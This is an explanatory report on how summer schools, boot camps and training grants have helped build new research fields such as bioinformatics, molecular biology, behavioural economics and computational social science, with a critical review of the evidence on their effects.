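The study had no comparison group, although rejected applicants could have served as one. Each programme received 54 applications on average and made offers to 24% of applicants, so the programmes must have turned away hundreds of people over the decade. An evaluator could have looked up the rejected applicants' publications, as Jacob and colleagues did for cancer researchers. This would have been worth doing because the scheme took 25 to 30% of the library's grant budget in 2012, when the National Institutes of Health as a whole spent less than 5% on research training.

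The grants may have had their largest effect on the field's capacity to train others. A third of the directors of the programmes that won funding in 2017 had trained on the library's grants. But the library had paid for so much of the country's training in the subject that many future directors would have passed through its programmes whether or not the teaching improved them.

The National Library of Medicine ran short courses for people who could not spend years in training. While it was supporting 18 university centres, it taught more than 7,000 people a year to use its biological databases. It also paid for a short course in biomedical informatics, held for many years at Woods Hole. Valerie Florance took the course in 1993, when she directed a medical library at the University of Rochester, and later ran the National Library's grant programmes. The National Library's *Building on success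 charting the NLM biomedical informatics course for the future* (2017) reports that participants found the course gave them more credibility at their own institutions, which is a benefit of certification but not necessarily of the teaching. Outside government, the volunteer organisation Software Carpentry has taught basic programming to researchers in many fields, usually in two-day workshops.

### Bruins-in-Genomics

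The University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) tried to reach people before they had chosen a graduate degree. In 2016 it launched Bruins-in-Genomics, an 8-to-10-week summer programme for undergraduates that emphasised recruiting women and minorities underrepresented in the field. In *Bruins-in-Genomics*, Coller, Beggs and colleagues (2022) describe the programme and compare its students with people who were offered a place but declined it.

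In the first two weeks, postdoctoral researchers run workshops on the Unix operating system, the programming languages Python and R, and the standard steps for analysing DNA and RNA sequences. Students then join a laboratory with skills they can use there. They do research from the third week, in pairs where possible so that they can teach each other. Each student has a faculty mentor and a "daily mentor", usually a doctoral student or postdoctoral researcher, who works with them on the project. Students also have a weekly journal club, and at the end the pairs present posters to people from the laboratories. Organisers check in weeks 1, 2 and 4 for students and mentors who are not getting on.

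Of the students accepted for the first three summers, 111 attended and 72 declined. The two groups had similar grades and similar shares of women and minority students. Coller and colleagues looked people up on LinkedIn and other public websites, which avoided the low response rate of their alumni survey (70 of 187). They found career information for 86% of those who attended and 81% of those who declined. The table covers people who had finished their first degree. The figures for men are the totals minus the figures for women.

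| Group | Outcome | Attended | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Entered graduate school | 75% (69 of 92) | 59% (34 of 58) |
| Everyone | Entered a PhD | 47% (43 of 92) | 34% (20 of 58) |
| Women | Entered graduate school | 76% (38 of 50) | 44% (14 of 32) |
| Women | Entered a PhD | 58% (29 of 50) | 25% (8 of 32) |
| Men | Entered graduate school | 74% (31 of 42) | 77% (20 of 26) |
| Men | Entered a PhD | 33% (14 of 42) | 46% (12 of 26) |
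| Underrepresented minorities | Entered graduate school | 69% (20 of 29) | 75% (12 of 16) |
| Underrepresented minorities | Entered a PhD | 41% (12 of 29) | 38% (6 of 16) |

(The paper prints 57% for women who attended and entered a PhD, but 29 of 50 is 58%.)

The difference in graduate school entry for the whole group is 16 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 1 to 32), so the true difference could be almost zero or very large. For PhDs the difference is 12 points (about −4 to 28), which could easily be due to chance. The gap is wider for graduate study in bioinformatics, biology, computing or mathematics, with 59% of those who attended entering one of these fields, compared with 38% of those who declined. Perhaps the programme influenced which subject students chose more than whether they went to graduate school.

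Coller and colleagues found that the association between attending the programme and entering a PhD was significantly stronger for women than for men, but they describe their findings on women as a hypothesis for later studies to test. Their caution is justified, because the difference came from those who declined a place. Of those who attended, 76% of women and 74% of men went to graduate school, compared with 44% of women and 77% of men who declined. More than half of the women who declined had jobs instead. The programme may have encouraged women who would otherwise have looked for work. Or women who already planned to look for work may have been more likely to decline, which would produce the same gap even if the programme had no effect.

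Across the whole group, students who attended are hard to compare with those who declined a place. Students who gave up most of a summer to do research were probably already leaning towards a research career, and some of those who declined may have attended a similar programme elsewhere. The minority students who declined were also closer to finishing their degrees than those who attended, and some may have declined because they already had a graduate place. The comparison included only 16 of them, so the lack of a visible gain for minority students is weak evidence about whether the programme helped them.

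The survey answers were much more favourable than the comparison. All 70 respondents said they had learned useful skills, and 46 of them, about two-thirds, said the programme had inspired them to go to graduate school. But 59% of the students who declined still went to graduate school, so many of those 46 might have gone anyway.

UCLA may now be able to run a better comparison. Applications rose from 110 in 2017 to 321 in 2020, and the 2019 class had 49 students. If the selection committee kept its scores, there may be enough applicants near the cut-off to compare those who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed.

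### Training at a distance in Africa

Many African universities lacked local specialists who could teach bioinformatics. H3ABioNet, a network of bioinformatics groups that supports African research on genetics and health, had brought people together for workshops, but travel and accommodation were expensive and visas took a long time. Some participants went home to institutions without the equipment to use what they had learned. *Designing a course model for distance-based online bioinformatics training in Africa* (Gurwitz, Aron and colleagues, 2017) describes a free three-month introductory course that H3ABioNet designed to avoid these problems.

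In 2016 the course enrolled 364 people in 20 local classrooms across 10 countries. The classes met twice a week. Staff downloaded recorded lectures of about 15 minutes each beforehand, so a class could go ahead even if its internet connection failed. Students watched the lectures together and then asked the lecturer questions over a video link connecting all the classrooms. Volunteer teaching assistants, several of them doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers, helped in person. The exercises mostly used web-based tools, which students could also open at home. All the lecturers worked in Africa, except for the European experts who gave one guest lecture.

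A little over half of the students, 195, completed the course, which required handing in at least 90% of the practical assignments and scoring at least 60% overall in the assessments. This is a much stricter standard than Neuromatch Academy's, so the two programmes' completion rates cannot be compared. Completing H3ABioNet's course is fairly good evidence that a student learned some basic bioinformatics. Gurwitz and colleagues give no career outcomes, and the organisers had agreed to keep the course evaluation confidential, so it is unknown whether graduates used what they learned in their research.

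Demand for bioinformatics training was high enough to create waiting lists. *Delivering blended bioinformatics training in resource-limited settings* describes the 2017 classroom in Sudan, where most of the 73 participants came from the previous year's waiting list. They included people with a master's or doctorate who were no longer studying (34%) and people without a job (12%), whom a university degree programme would probably have missed. Staff chose people from the list based on their interest and grasp of basic molecular biology. Choosing by lottery instead would have given the course a randomised comparison group at almost no extra cost. *Current data science capacity building initiatives for health researchers in LMICs* reports that 4,466 people had taken at least one of H3ABioNet's courses by May 2021.

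A country needs more than an introductory course to produce its own bioinformatics researchers. *Expanding Research Capacity in Sub-Saharan Africa Through Informatics, Bioinformatics, and Data Science* (Shaffer, Mather and colleagues, 2019) describes how the University of Sciences, Techniques and Technologies of Bamako, in Mali, built up its training over almost two decades, much of it in partnership with Tulane University in New Orleans. A medical informatics programme trained five people from 1999 to 2003, all of whom earned master's degrees in public health. Its successor gave long-term training to seven people and short workshops to 53 between 2004 and 2011. The university started a master's degree in bioinformatics in 2015 with H3ABioNet's help, and in 2017 another programme began to pay for scholarships, staff training and small student research projects.

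Shaffer and colleagues report a large rise in publications, but their figures cover only the first five trainees. On average, each published 0.10 papers a year as first or second author in 2000–2003 and 0.79 a year in 2004–2017. Papers on which they were third author or later rose from 0.40 to 1.41 a year. (These rates come from the paper's table and match its publication counts, but the abstract gives different ones.) With so few people, one or two prolific researchers could account for most of the increase. The "pre-training" years also fall within the programme, when the trainees were studying for their degrees. Most researchers publish more as their careers advance, and Mali had several large malaria projects in these years, which would have given the trainees data and co-authors. The increase was statistically significant, but that doesn't separate the effect of training from these other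 causes.

It is also unclear how much of this work was bioinformatics. The trainees' later papers were mainly about malaria control, vaccines and epidemiology. When Shaffer and colleagues searched a database of medical papers for "Mali bioinformatics", they found 63 publications up to November 2018, compared with 8,027 for the Netherlands, which has a similar population. More encouragingly, some trainees from the two early programmes became investigators on the malaria project and the bioinformatics programme that followed, and former trainees went on to train others, as in the American programmes. But Mali had few companies that could employ bioinformaticians, so most graduates could look for work only in universities, research projects and government health agencies.

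### Working as a service to biologists

In Britain, where jobs were easier to find, many bioinformaticians were unhappy with how biologists and universities treated them. A biologist with a large set of data needs someone to analyse it, and may think of that person as a technician rather than a fellow researcher. In 2010 and 2011, Bartlett and colleagues surveyed 326 British academics working in and around bioinformatics, out of about 1,000 they had invited. Just under half (47.6%) agreed that bioinformatics is a service, and 27.3% disagreed. The paper reports the same two percentages for the statement that bioinformatics is a distinct discipline, so one pair may be a misprint. Respondents could agree that bioinformatics is a service without approving of it, and several complained about being seen that way.

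Respondents' views of bioinformatics depended partly on their field and career stage. Those who described their work as bioinformatics were less likely to call the field a service, while those who described their work as biology were less likely to call it a discipline. Junior researchers were more likely than senior ones to consider it a discipline, perhaps because they had entered a field that already had its own courses and journals. Bartlett and colleagues also report that people who took their first degrees during the genome project were less likely to see the field as a service than those who took theirs earlier, but this difference is small and uncertain. Only about a fifth of respondents worked in a department or centre specialising in bioinformatics. The rest mostly depended on departments of biology, medicine, computer science or statistics for their jobs and promotion.

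Lewis and colleagues used the same survey, along with 31 interviews at five universities, to find out what this meant for people's careers. Many of the complaints were about authorship. In biology, the first author of a paper has usually done most of the work and the last author usually leads the laboratory. Bioinformaticians were often listed in the middle, even when the paper depended on their analysis. One senior lecturer said that only first and last authorship counted for promotion and for the national assessment of university research. A research fellow described colleagues who "forgot" to list them as an author.

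Much of bioinformaticians' best work was software or databases that other scientists could use, but respondents said that biologists and funders often gave no credit for these. Biologists held most seats on funding panels, and some applicants found that the panels considered their proposals neither exciting biology nor exciting computer science. One scientific curator who had contributed bioinformatics work to several papers in *Nature* and *Science* was still told that success would require "real experiments".

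These complaints are consistent and come from people at every level, from doctoral students to professors. But people chose whether to reply, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to do so. Neither paper compares bioinformaticians' promotions or grants with those of biologists of similar ability, so neither can show how large the penalty was. Interdisciplinary researchers in other fields may face similar penalties. Bartlett and colleagues expected attitudes in bioinformatics to change as younger people took over.

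Laboratories also needed people to do service work. One lecturer in the survey said that a lack of skilled bioinformaticians was holding up biological research, and wanted separate service staff to help laboratories with their data. A graduate who takes such a job may be very useful to the field, but will have little time or money to pursue their own ideas. The National Library of Medicine wanted its grants to produce researchers who would advance the field, but the share of trainees with university jobs does not show how many had the chance to do so. To find out, an evaluator would need to know which trainees led their own projects, and would have to count software as well as papers.

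## What part did summer schools play in other new fields?

Molecular biology, behavioural economics and computational social science all had summer schools early on, and people in each field credit the school with helping it grow. None lasted more than three weeks, but even a short school may help a new field by teaching scattered people the same methods and introducing them to one another, as the Woods Hole course probably did for computational neuroscience.

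### The phage course

Bacteriophages, or phages, are viruses that infect bacteria. In the early 1940s Max Delbrück, a physicist at Vanderbilt University, was using them to study how living things copy themselves, since a single phage can produce some 200 more in half an hour. Until 1944 most people in this small field worked on phages they had isolated themselves, so they could hardly compare results. Delbrück then negotiated a "phage treaty", in which researchers agreed to concentrate on seven phages that all infect the same strain of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* (National Academy of Sciences, *Biographical Memoirs*, 1993).

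In 1945 Delbrück started a three-week course at the Biological Laboratory in Cold Spring Harbor, New York. According to the Long Island Biological Association's *Annual Report of the Biological Laboratory* (1945), students were to do experiments on three half-days a week and work through the results on three others. They would learn to count phages, breed bacteria that resisted them, and measure how long a phage takes to multiply inside a cell and how many new phages it produces. Applicants had to pass a test on calculus, exponential functions and arithmetic with large numbers, which not all biologists knew at the time.

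The early classes were more mixed than the course's reputation for bringing physicists into biology suggests. The six students in 1945 included a professor of bacteriology, a graduate student in chemistry and three research associates. At least two were already working with phages that summer. Of the 12 students in 1946, eight had doctorates and five came from biochemistry departments, according to the Long Island Biological Association's *Annual Report of the Biological Laboratory* (1946). They worked in pairs to save materials, and the laboratory found that they taught each other more as a result. The laboratory listed nobody from a physics department until 1947, when the 15 students included Philip Morrison, a physicist at Cornell, and Leo Szilard, a physicist who had become a professor of biophysics at Chicago.

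The course cost very little. The laboratory took in $120 in tuition in 1945 and $330 in 1946, when it recorded only $122.62 in course expenses, which can hardly have included a salary for Delbrück. The laboratory had its own buildings and depended on local members' contributions, rents and research contracts.

Several students each year stayed on to do small research projects. In 1947 Szilard and Aaron Novick, another student on the course, used the time to cross two of the standard phages (Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, 1947). Former students also taught and recruited others. Mark Adams took the course in 1946 and was teaching it a year later. The biologist Karl Gordon Lark recalled in an oral history that Szilard had advised him to spend a summer on the phage course or a course in California (Lark, 2015). Lark asked for work to pay the tuition, and although there were no jobs, Adams gave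 him a place.

The course ran for 26 summers and taught well over 400 people. Of about 130 who attended the first ten courses, at least 30 (23%) became recognised phage researchers or bacterial geneticists. That is a high share for a three-week course, though some of those people were already in the field or about to enter it. The National Academy of Sciences memoir concludes only that the course must at least have confirmed their interest. Many of the other 100 may have used the methods in other research, which this count would miss.

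Molecular biology had other sources too. Wyatt (1972) notes in *When does Information become Knowledge?* that scientists generally date the field from a 1944 paper by Avery, MacLeod and McCarty, published a year before the first course. That paper identified DNA as the substance that carries inherited traits between bacteria. *Chromosome replication, cell growth, division and shape*, a memoir by a bacteriologist, credits the field to Delbrück's group and a group of chemists led by Arthur Kornberg, and says the two hardly exchanged information. If that is right, much of the new science developed among people the phage course did not connect.

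### The Russell Sage institutes in behavioural economics

Behavioural economics uses psychology to explain economic decisions. Phage research had few opponents, but many economists in the 1980s were hostile to behavioural economics. Eric Wanner, who funded much of the early work, remembers finance economists at a 1986 conference in Chicago trying to "laugh it out of existence". A doctoral student who wanted to work on it could easily have been the only one in their department.

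Wanner began supporting behavioural economics at the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, which also paid for the first centres in theoretical neuroscience. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman advised him that it was futile to support psychologists who wanted to influence economics, and that economists willing to be influenced needed the money. An early grant therefore paid for the economist Richard Thaler to spend 1983–84 with Kahneman in Vancouver. Wanner later became president of the Russell Sage Foundation, which put $8.3 million into the field between 1986 and about 2011.

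In 1994 the foundation started a two-week summer institute, also Kahneman's idea, for about 30 advanced doctoral students and junior faculty. It has usually run every two years, and the 2026 institute was the sixteenth, so there have been fewer than 500 places in all. The foundation covers participants' housing, most meals and most of their travel. Its grant for 2026 was $199,998, or about $6,700 per participant.

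The programmes that the economist David Laibson has published since 2008 show that the teaching has changed little. Laibson and Matthew Rabin give many of the lectures. Each year they have covered how people judge gains and losses against a reference point, why people procrastinate, and how people misjudge probabilities. Visiting economists then apply these ideas to finance, labour markets or poverty. Most afternoons end with office hours, when students can discuss their own research with people whose papers they have read. The last lecture is usually called "Going Forth and Doing Research".

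According to the Russell Sage Foundation's *2026 Behavioral Economics Summer Institute*, most leaders in behavioural economics have attended one of the foundation's institutes. Laibson was a student there, as were Terrance Odean of Berkeley and Sendhil Mullainathan, who won a MacArthur "genius" award in 2002 and came back to teach. But the foundation gives no figures for its claim about leaders, and the share of leaders who attended is different from the share of participants who became leaders. If 30 of the field's 40 leaders attended, then most leaders did attend, but over 90% of participants still did not become leaders.

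The selection effect is also likely to be large. The Russell Sage Foundation asks referees for each applicant's approximate rank in their doctoral class and for comparisons with earlier participants. A school that picks the 30 most promising young economists interested in a small subject will probably teach many of that subject's future leaders, even if the lectures are useless. An evaluator could also use the reference letters to find rejected applicants of similar promise for a comparison group.

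Colin Camerer of Caltech called the foundation's support the best social-science investment, dollar for dollar, that any foundation had made. He knows the field well, but he has also taught at the institute. In *A sense of mission* (2012), a history of the two foundations' programme up to 1992, Heukelom argues that the money was modest and that it helped mainly by giving Kahneman, Thaler and their associates a sense of mission. The first summer institute came after this period, so it joined a movement that already had leaders and a purpose.

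Those leaders continued to meet elsewhere. Camerer, Thaler, Rabin, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec spent 1997–98 together at CASBS, a research centre for the behavioural sciences at Stanford. Loewenstein told Heukelom (*Building and Defining Behavioral Economics*, 2011) that they met there to decide what to call their subject, and that he had wanted "psychological economics". He dates this to 1994, but the centre's date of 1997–98 is probably more reliable. Either way, the field had not yet settled on a name when the summer institutes began.

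### The Summer Institutes in Computational Social Science

Computational social science studies people's behaviour with large digital data sets, such as social media posts and government records. These data became available faster than social scientists learned to analyse them, much as genome data had for biologists. In 2017 Chris Bail and Matthew Salganik founded the Summer Institutes in Computational Social Science, or SICSS, to offer free two-week courses to graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior faculty. Participants hear lectures on subjects such as automated text analysis and experiments on social media, do group exercises and start joint research projects.

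Bail and Salganik dealt with the shortage of places by letting former students run the course elsewhere. SICSS's *Summer Institutes in Computational Social Science 2018 Post-mortem* (2018) reports that alumni of the first institute ran seven partner sites the following year. There were 11 partner sites in 2019, 20 in 2021 and 31 in 2022. The main site streams lectures to the others, and anyone can use the teaching materials for free. A local organiser therefore needs a room, some money and people to help with exercises, but does not have to persuade a dozen well-known researchers to visit.

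More than 2,200 people from 500 universities have taken part in the Summer Institutes in Computational Social Science (SICSS), at 53 locations. SICSS has raised over $1.5 million to sponsor sites, which is about $700 per participant, although host universities probably also contributed staff time and space. The Russell Sage and Sloan foundations have also supported the programme, and in 2021 they helped fund 25 research grants to teams of participants.

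SICSS says participants have created more than 100 projects, including papers, software and efforts to build the research community. That is about one project for every 22 participants. The count probably misses some papers and includes others that participants would have written anyway.

The organisers are unusually open about how the teaching went, and each year they publish "post-mortems" in which the sites describe what worked and what they would change. At the University of Helsinki site, students were supposed to read seven chapters of a textbook and learn the basics of the programming language R before they arrived. About half of the feedback survey respondents felt underprepared, and the organisers concluded that they had left too much to students' self-discipline. The post-mortems are useful to future organisers, but they do not cover participants' later research.

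Even short-term learning is hard to measure when people come and go. *Democratizing Machine Learning for Interdisciplinary Scholars* (2022) reports on a series of online tutorials for the same field. The videos had more than 10,000 views, but the organisers could match only 18 people's answers from before and after the series, too few for a statistical test.

Career surveys have the same weakness. *USEQIP* (2026) describes an undergraduate summer school in quantum information, another young field. The organisers wrote to all 198 alumni from 2018 to 2025, and 36 (18%) replied. Of the 33 who had finished their first degrees, 18 (55%) were still in the field and another nine were in a related one. With so few replies, the true share could be much lower. The organisers also looked up alumni's public online profiles, as UCLA's evaluators did for Bruins-in-Genomics.

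### Did the schools standardise methods and link people?

The phage course best supports the idea that a school can standardise methods. Its students learned to use the same viruses and the same bacterium, so one laboratory could check another's results. But the treaty had fixed the choice of organism a year before the course began. The course added practice at the bench, which is hard to get from an agreement or a paper. Maloy (2024), in *Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Courses in Phage and Bacterial Genetics*, credits this course and its successors with spreading new methods to laboratories around the world, and adds that published manuals spread them further. Maloy was writing for the laboratory's own press, but the claim is plausible.

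The behavioural economics institute could standardise a set of models and questions, but economists did not need to share an organism or a piece of equipment. SICSS sends the same lectures to every site, yet its participants come from 150 academic fields and their programming skills vary widely, as they did in Helsinki. It has probably given many people a shared starting point, which is much less than a shared method.

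All three schools produced former students who came back to teach or run sites, so they connected at least some people. Delbrück also started yearly phage meetings. Eight people came to the first in 1947, and hundreds attended over the following years. It is harder to tell how many of these connections depended on the schools, because people in a small field tend to meet anyway, at conferences or through supervisors. To find out, an evaluator could compare how often participants and rejected applicants later wrote papers with members of the class.

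### Fields that did not take off

Most histories of new fields cover fields that survived, which makes it easy to overrate whatever those fields had in common. If nine out of ten successful fields had a summer school, that would be evidence that the schools helped only if they were less common in fields that faded, and nobody seems to have counted how many of those had one.

The sociologist Nicholas Mullins studied the phage group in *The development of a scientific specialty* (1972) and later developed a model of how groups of researchers grow into specialties. According to the summary in Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary*, most groups fail, and a close group's success depends on whether it has a research programme, which its students then carry to other institutions. On this view, a summer school can spread a good research programme but cannot make up for the lack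 of one.

An older form of behavioural economics is a useful comparison. *A History of Behavioral Economics and its applications* (Svorenčík and Truc, 2022) describes several groups that used the name decades before Kahneman and Thaler became known for it. George Katona surveyed consumers at Michigan. Herbert Simon, at Carnegie Mellon, studied how firms make decisions with limited information and won a Nobel prize in 1978. By the mid-1980s the subject had a society, an annual conference and at least three journals. Yet these older approaches stayed on the margins of economics, and the society was inactive from 1988 to 1992.

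A society, journals and a famous founder were not enough for the older groups to succeed. The lack of a summer school does not explain why, because Kahneman's approach already dominated the Sloan programme by 1985, nine years before the first Russell Sage institute. Svorenčík and Truc point to other differences. The older groups rejected much of standard economics, seldom used the mathematics that economists expected, and often published in their own specialist journals. Kahneman, Thaler and their colleagues proposed changes to the standard models and aimed to publish in the leading general journals. The summer institute probably sped up the growth of a field that was already growing, and gave young economists some protection from hostile departments.

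Delbrück's own career offers a closer comparison, because the founder and the place were the same. In the early 1950s he became interested in how organisms sense the world and began studying *Phycomyces*, a fungus whose stalks bend towards light. Cold Spring Harbor had a course on this organism too, but research on it never grew nearly as large as molecular biology. The difference may be due to the organism, the question or what other scientists were discovering at the time. Comparing the two courses' students could at least show whether the *Phycomyces* course failed to attract good people, or attracted them but gave them less to work on.

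## Do short courses make people better researchers?

Histories of summer schools mostly record who attended and who later became prominent. Two careful studies compared people who attended short courses with similar people who did not, and their results differed. One found no detectable benefit from boot camps for American doctoral students. The other, the randomised trial of mentoring for women in economics, found that a two-day workshop led to more publications and better jobs.

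### Boot camps for doctoral students

*Null effects of boot camps and short-format training for PhD students* (Feldon, Jeong and colleagues, 2017) followed 294 students who began life science doctorates at 53 American institutions in autumn 2014. Forty-eight of them attended a boot camp or bridge programme in the summer before or after their first year. The boot camps lasted from two days to two weeks and typically taught research design, statistics or scientific writing. The bridge programmes ran for four to eight weeks and also tried to help students settle into the research community. In December 2016 the two main American science funders had $27.8 million in active grants for such programmes.

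Each student submitted a research proposal or report that they had written alone, once before the doctorate and again at the end of the first and second years. Two biologists scored each piece without knowing who wrote it, giving up to three points for each of 13 aspects, such as framing a testable hypothesis, choosing controls and analysing data. Yearly surveys asked about students' confidence in their research skills, their commitment to the degree and their relationships with supervisors and colleagues. Feldon and colleagues also counted the students' publications and checked them against the citations.

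They made 115 comparisons between students who had attended a programme and those who had not. If the programmes had no effect, chance alone would produce about six statistically significant differences on average. They found only two, or four after adjusting for students' backgrounds, and all favoured the students who had not attended. None remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

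The blind scoring makes this much better evidence than a satisfaction survey. But the students were not randomly assigned, and universities may have steered those they thought likely to struggle towards the extra training. If so, the training could have helped those students even though the two groups had equal results. Feldon and colleagues adjusted for undergraduate research experience, and for earlier writing scores in some comparisons, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

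The study was also too small to detect modest gains. With 48 students in one group and 246 in the other, a difference on any single measure would have to be roughly 0.3 standard deviations to be statistically significant. That is about the gap between an average student and one who does better than 62% of the class. Even if boot camps had an effect of that size, a study this small would miss it about half the time. The results therefore make large improvements unlikely, but a few days of teaching could still have produced small ones.

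Feldon and colleagues had expected no benefit, because people generally learn more when teaching is spread out. They cite an experiment in which students who took a statistics course over six months did better than those who covered the same material in eight weeks. Learners often feel that concentrated teaching works better, which may be why boot camps get such good reviews. A boot camp on experimental design may also come too early for doctoral students, who seem to make little progress in design until they can use the literature and frame a hypothesis.

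### The Carpentries' reply

The Carpentries, which includes Software Carpentry, runs two-day workshops on programming and data handling. It published a reply by Karen Word, *When Do Workshops Work?*, with contributions from several others who run short courses. Word agrees that a longer course is better when available, but doubts the study shows that short courses are useless.

Word's most convincing objection is that Feldon and colleagues pooled programmes with different aims. Data analysis was a focus for 26 of the 48 students and academic writing for 21. If the programmes covering data analysis improved that skill by 0.4 standard deviations and the others did not improve it at all, the average gain across the 48 students would be about 0.2, which a study of this size would usually miss. Programming was a focus for 23 students, but none of the measures the paper describes tests it, so a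 student could have learned to write useful code without doing better on any of them.

Word also points out that doctoral students later take ordinary courses, which may cover the same material. Students who skipped the boot camp could then have caught up before their first-year writing was scored, in which case the boot camp gave its students little more than a head start of a few months. This objection matters more for new fields, where there may be no later course. A biologist who learned modelling at Woods Hole in 1992 probably could not have taken a similar class at home the following term.

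Finally, Word argues that a short course is often the only option, because there may be too few teachers for a full course and working researchers may not have time for weekly classes. This is a good reason to compare a workshop with no training at all. Even a small gain could justify two days of someone's time, but Word's argument is not evidence that workshops produce one.

### What participants say about themselves

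As evidence of a gain, Word cites a Carpentries survey, begun in 2017, of people who had taken a workshop at least six months earlier. The Carpentries' *Our long-term assessment results are in!* (2017) reports about 530 respondents, or roughly 2% of the more than 27,000 people taught by then. *Analysis of the Carpentries' Long-Term Feedback Survey* (Jordan, Marwick and colleagues, 2017) covers 476 of the responses. The share of people who did not use tools such as programming languages and databases fell from 17% before the workshop to 5% afterwards. Two-thirds of those who answered a question about new habits said they now used code to automate repetitive tasks.

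The 2017 announcement reports that 85% of respondents gained confidence in working with data, while Word gives 65%. Both figures could be right. If about 345 people said they gained confidence, they would be 85% of the roughly 405 who seem to have answered that part of the survey, but 65% of all 530.

A larger problem is that the survey has no comparison group. Many respondents were graduate students, who tend to program more as their research advances anyway. Respondents also had to recall how often they had used the tools before the workshop, in most cases more than a year earlier. Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that people with good experiences may have been more likely to reply. They found similar gains in confidence when they looked at surveys taken straight after workshops, but those surveys also depended on who chose to answer. Software Carpentry's *Independent Assessment of the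 Past Six Months* (2012) describes an earlier evaluation that also used interviews, observation and recordings of people's screens, which can show how someone works without relying on their memory.

Respondents were less positive about research output. When asked whether the tools had contributed to their academic writing, such as a paper or grant proposal, 27% said yes, 45% said no and the rest were unsure. The Carpentries (2020) later surveyed 263 people and again found that about a quarter credited a workshop with contributing to a paper, thesis or proposal. That would be a good result for a two-day course, if the respondents were right and typical of everyone who attended.

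More recent evaluations have the same weakness. *Modular, focused data science education improves biomedical learners' abilities* (Hartman, Payton and colleagues, 2025) evaluated DART, a free online programme from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. DART's staff grouped researchers by what they needed to learn and gave each group 10 to 15 hours of material, in modules of an hour or less. Hartman and colleagues registered their predictions in advance, so they could not pick the most flattering outcome later. Participants rated their ability to do various data tasks on a scale from 1 (no idea how to begin) to 4 (sure they could manage the task). The average rating rose by 0.84 points among 48 people in the first round and by 0.62 among 239 in the second.

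Those are large increases, but they cover only about half of the people who enrolled. In the second round, 42% of participants showed no activity in their modules after the first day. There is also reason to doubt that the modules caused most of the gain. In the main analysis of the second round, people who completed all their modules gained only about 0.28 points more than people who completed none, and this difference could be due to chance. On that estimate, someone who completed no modules would still have raised their self-rating by about a third of a point or more. Participants also rated themselves on many skills that their own modules had not taught. Hartman and colleagues suggest that DART made people better at learning new skills for themselves. Participants may also have learned the skills at work, or judged themselves more generously the second time.

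A survey of a biomedical informatics boot camp at the University at Buffalo had even fewer responses. More than 400 people signed up for the boot camp's 23 free online lectures in 2023, but on average only 38 watched each one live and 50 opened the recording. *Surveying the Efficacy of an Open Access Biomedical Informatics Boot Camp* (Resendez, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) reports 68 replies. The number of respondents who considered themselves beginners fell from 23 (33.8%) to six (8.8%), but they rated both their earlier and later levels after the boot camp had ended. Nine people wrote that the lectures were too difficult and four that they were too elementary, a common problem when a course admits anyone. The survey is useful for planning the next boot camp, but it did not test what anyone had learned.

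### A two-day workshop for economists

The mentoring trial in economics provides much stronger evidence. It covered six of the American Economic Association's CeMENT workshops for junior faculty at research universities, held from 2004 to 2014. Each participant joined a group of four or five women in the same research area, with one or two senior economists as mentors. They read one another's draft papers or grant proposals beforehand and spent about an hour discussing each. In other sessions, panels of mentors talked about publishing, grants, teaching, tenure and work-life balance. The workshops included no classes in economics or statistics.

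More than 80 women applied to each of the early workshops. The organisers sorted eligible applicants by research area and chose participants at random within each area, taking five out of eight, for example. Blau and colleagues report that chance still made the participant and control groups uneven in 2006, when every applicant from a top-ten department got a place. The 2004 groups were better matched, and their five-year results are the most useful part of the interim evaluation. After adjustment for earlier top-tier papers and jobs at top-ten departments, participants were still 20 percentage points more likely than controls to have a paper in a top-tier journal, but the difference in grants was no longer statistically significant.

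For the final evaluation, Ginther and colleagues followed 365 women for between four and 14 years, using public records and CVs, and could not trace only seven of them. One complication was that 28 of the 163 women in the control group applied again and attended a later workshop. Counting them as participants would have undone the randomisation, because women who apply twice may be unusually determined. Ginther and colleagues therefore compared the groups as originally drawn and scaled up the difference:

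effect of attending = difference in average outcomes between the groups ÷ difference in the share who attended

If all the women drawn for a place attended, and 17% of the controls attended later, attendance differs by 83 percentage points between the groups. An 8-point gap in an outcome would then mean that attending had an effect of about 9.6 points (8 ÷ 0.83). The actual analysis also adjusted for workshop year and time since the doctorate. The table gives its main results, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

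| Outcome | Average for all 365 women | Effect of attending | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenured or tenure-track post | 74% | +11 points | 0 to 22 |
| Tenure at any institution | 55% | −5 points | −17 to 6 |
| Tenure at a top-50 institution | 13% | +9 points | 1 to 17 |
| Tenure at an institution outside the top 200 | 19% | −12 points | −22 to −2 |
| Publications before tenure | 7.3 | +1.6 | 0.4 to 2.8 |
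| Papers in the top five journals before tenure | 0.32 | +0.22 | 0.02 to 0.42 |
| Federal grants before tenure | 0.27 | +0.15 | −0.03 to 0.33 |

These effects are large for a two-day workshop, though the confidence intervals are wide and the true effects could be much smaller. The workshop does not seem to have raised the number of women with tenure, but participants were more likely to have it at a highly ranked institution and less likely to have it at an unranked one. Leading departments have a limited number of tenured posts, so some participants may have taken posts that would otherwise have gone to other economists. That would matter more to a new field trying to increase its total number of researchers than to an association trying to get more women into those departments.

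Blau and colleagues found little effect one year after the CeMENT workshops, but differences in publications were clearer after three years and larger after five. In the boot camp study, Feldon and colleagues followed students for only two years, so the lack of extra publications is weak evidence against boot camps. The lack of better writing scores is stronger evidence, since skills taught in a boot camp should show up sooner than papers do.

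### Did the workshop teach people or connect them?

CeMENT doesn't seem to have worked mainly by introducing women to future co-authors. In *Does Mentoring Increase the Collaboration Networks of Female Economists?*, Ginther and Na (2021) studied a larger sample of 512 women, including applicants to later workshops. Of the 3,161 papers that applicants had published before tenure, only 20 had come out of the workshops. Attending did lead to about three more co-authors per woman, an increase of roughly half, but nearly all of them were people from outside the workshops.

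Ginther and Na then compared women with the same number of co-authors. The effect on publications fell from 1.6 papers to about 0.6, while the effect on papers in top journals hardly changed. The researchers conclude that participants benefited from information and advice, which also helped them find collaborators. This is plausible, but the comparison cannot establish how much of the benefit came through collaborators. Women who write more papers usually gain co-authors, so the extra co-authors may be partly a result of publishing more.

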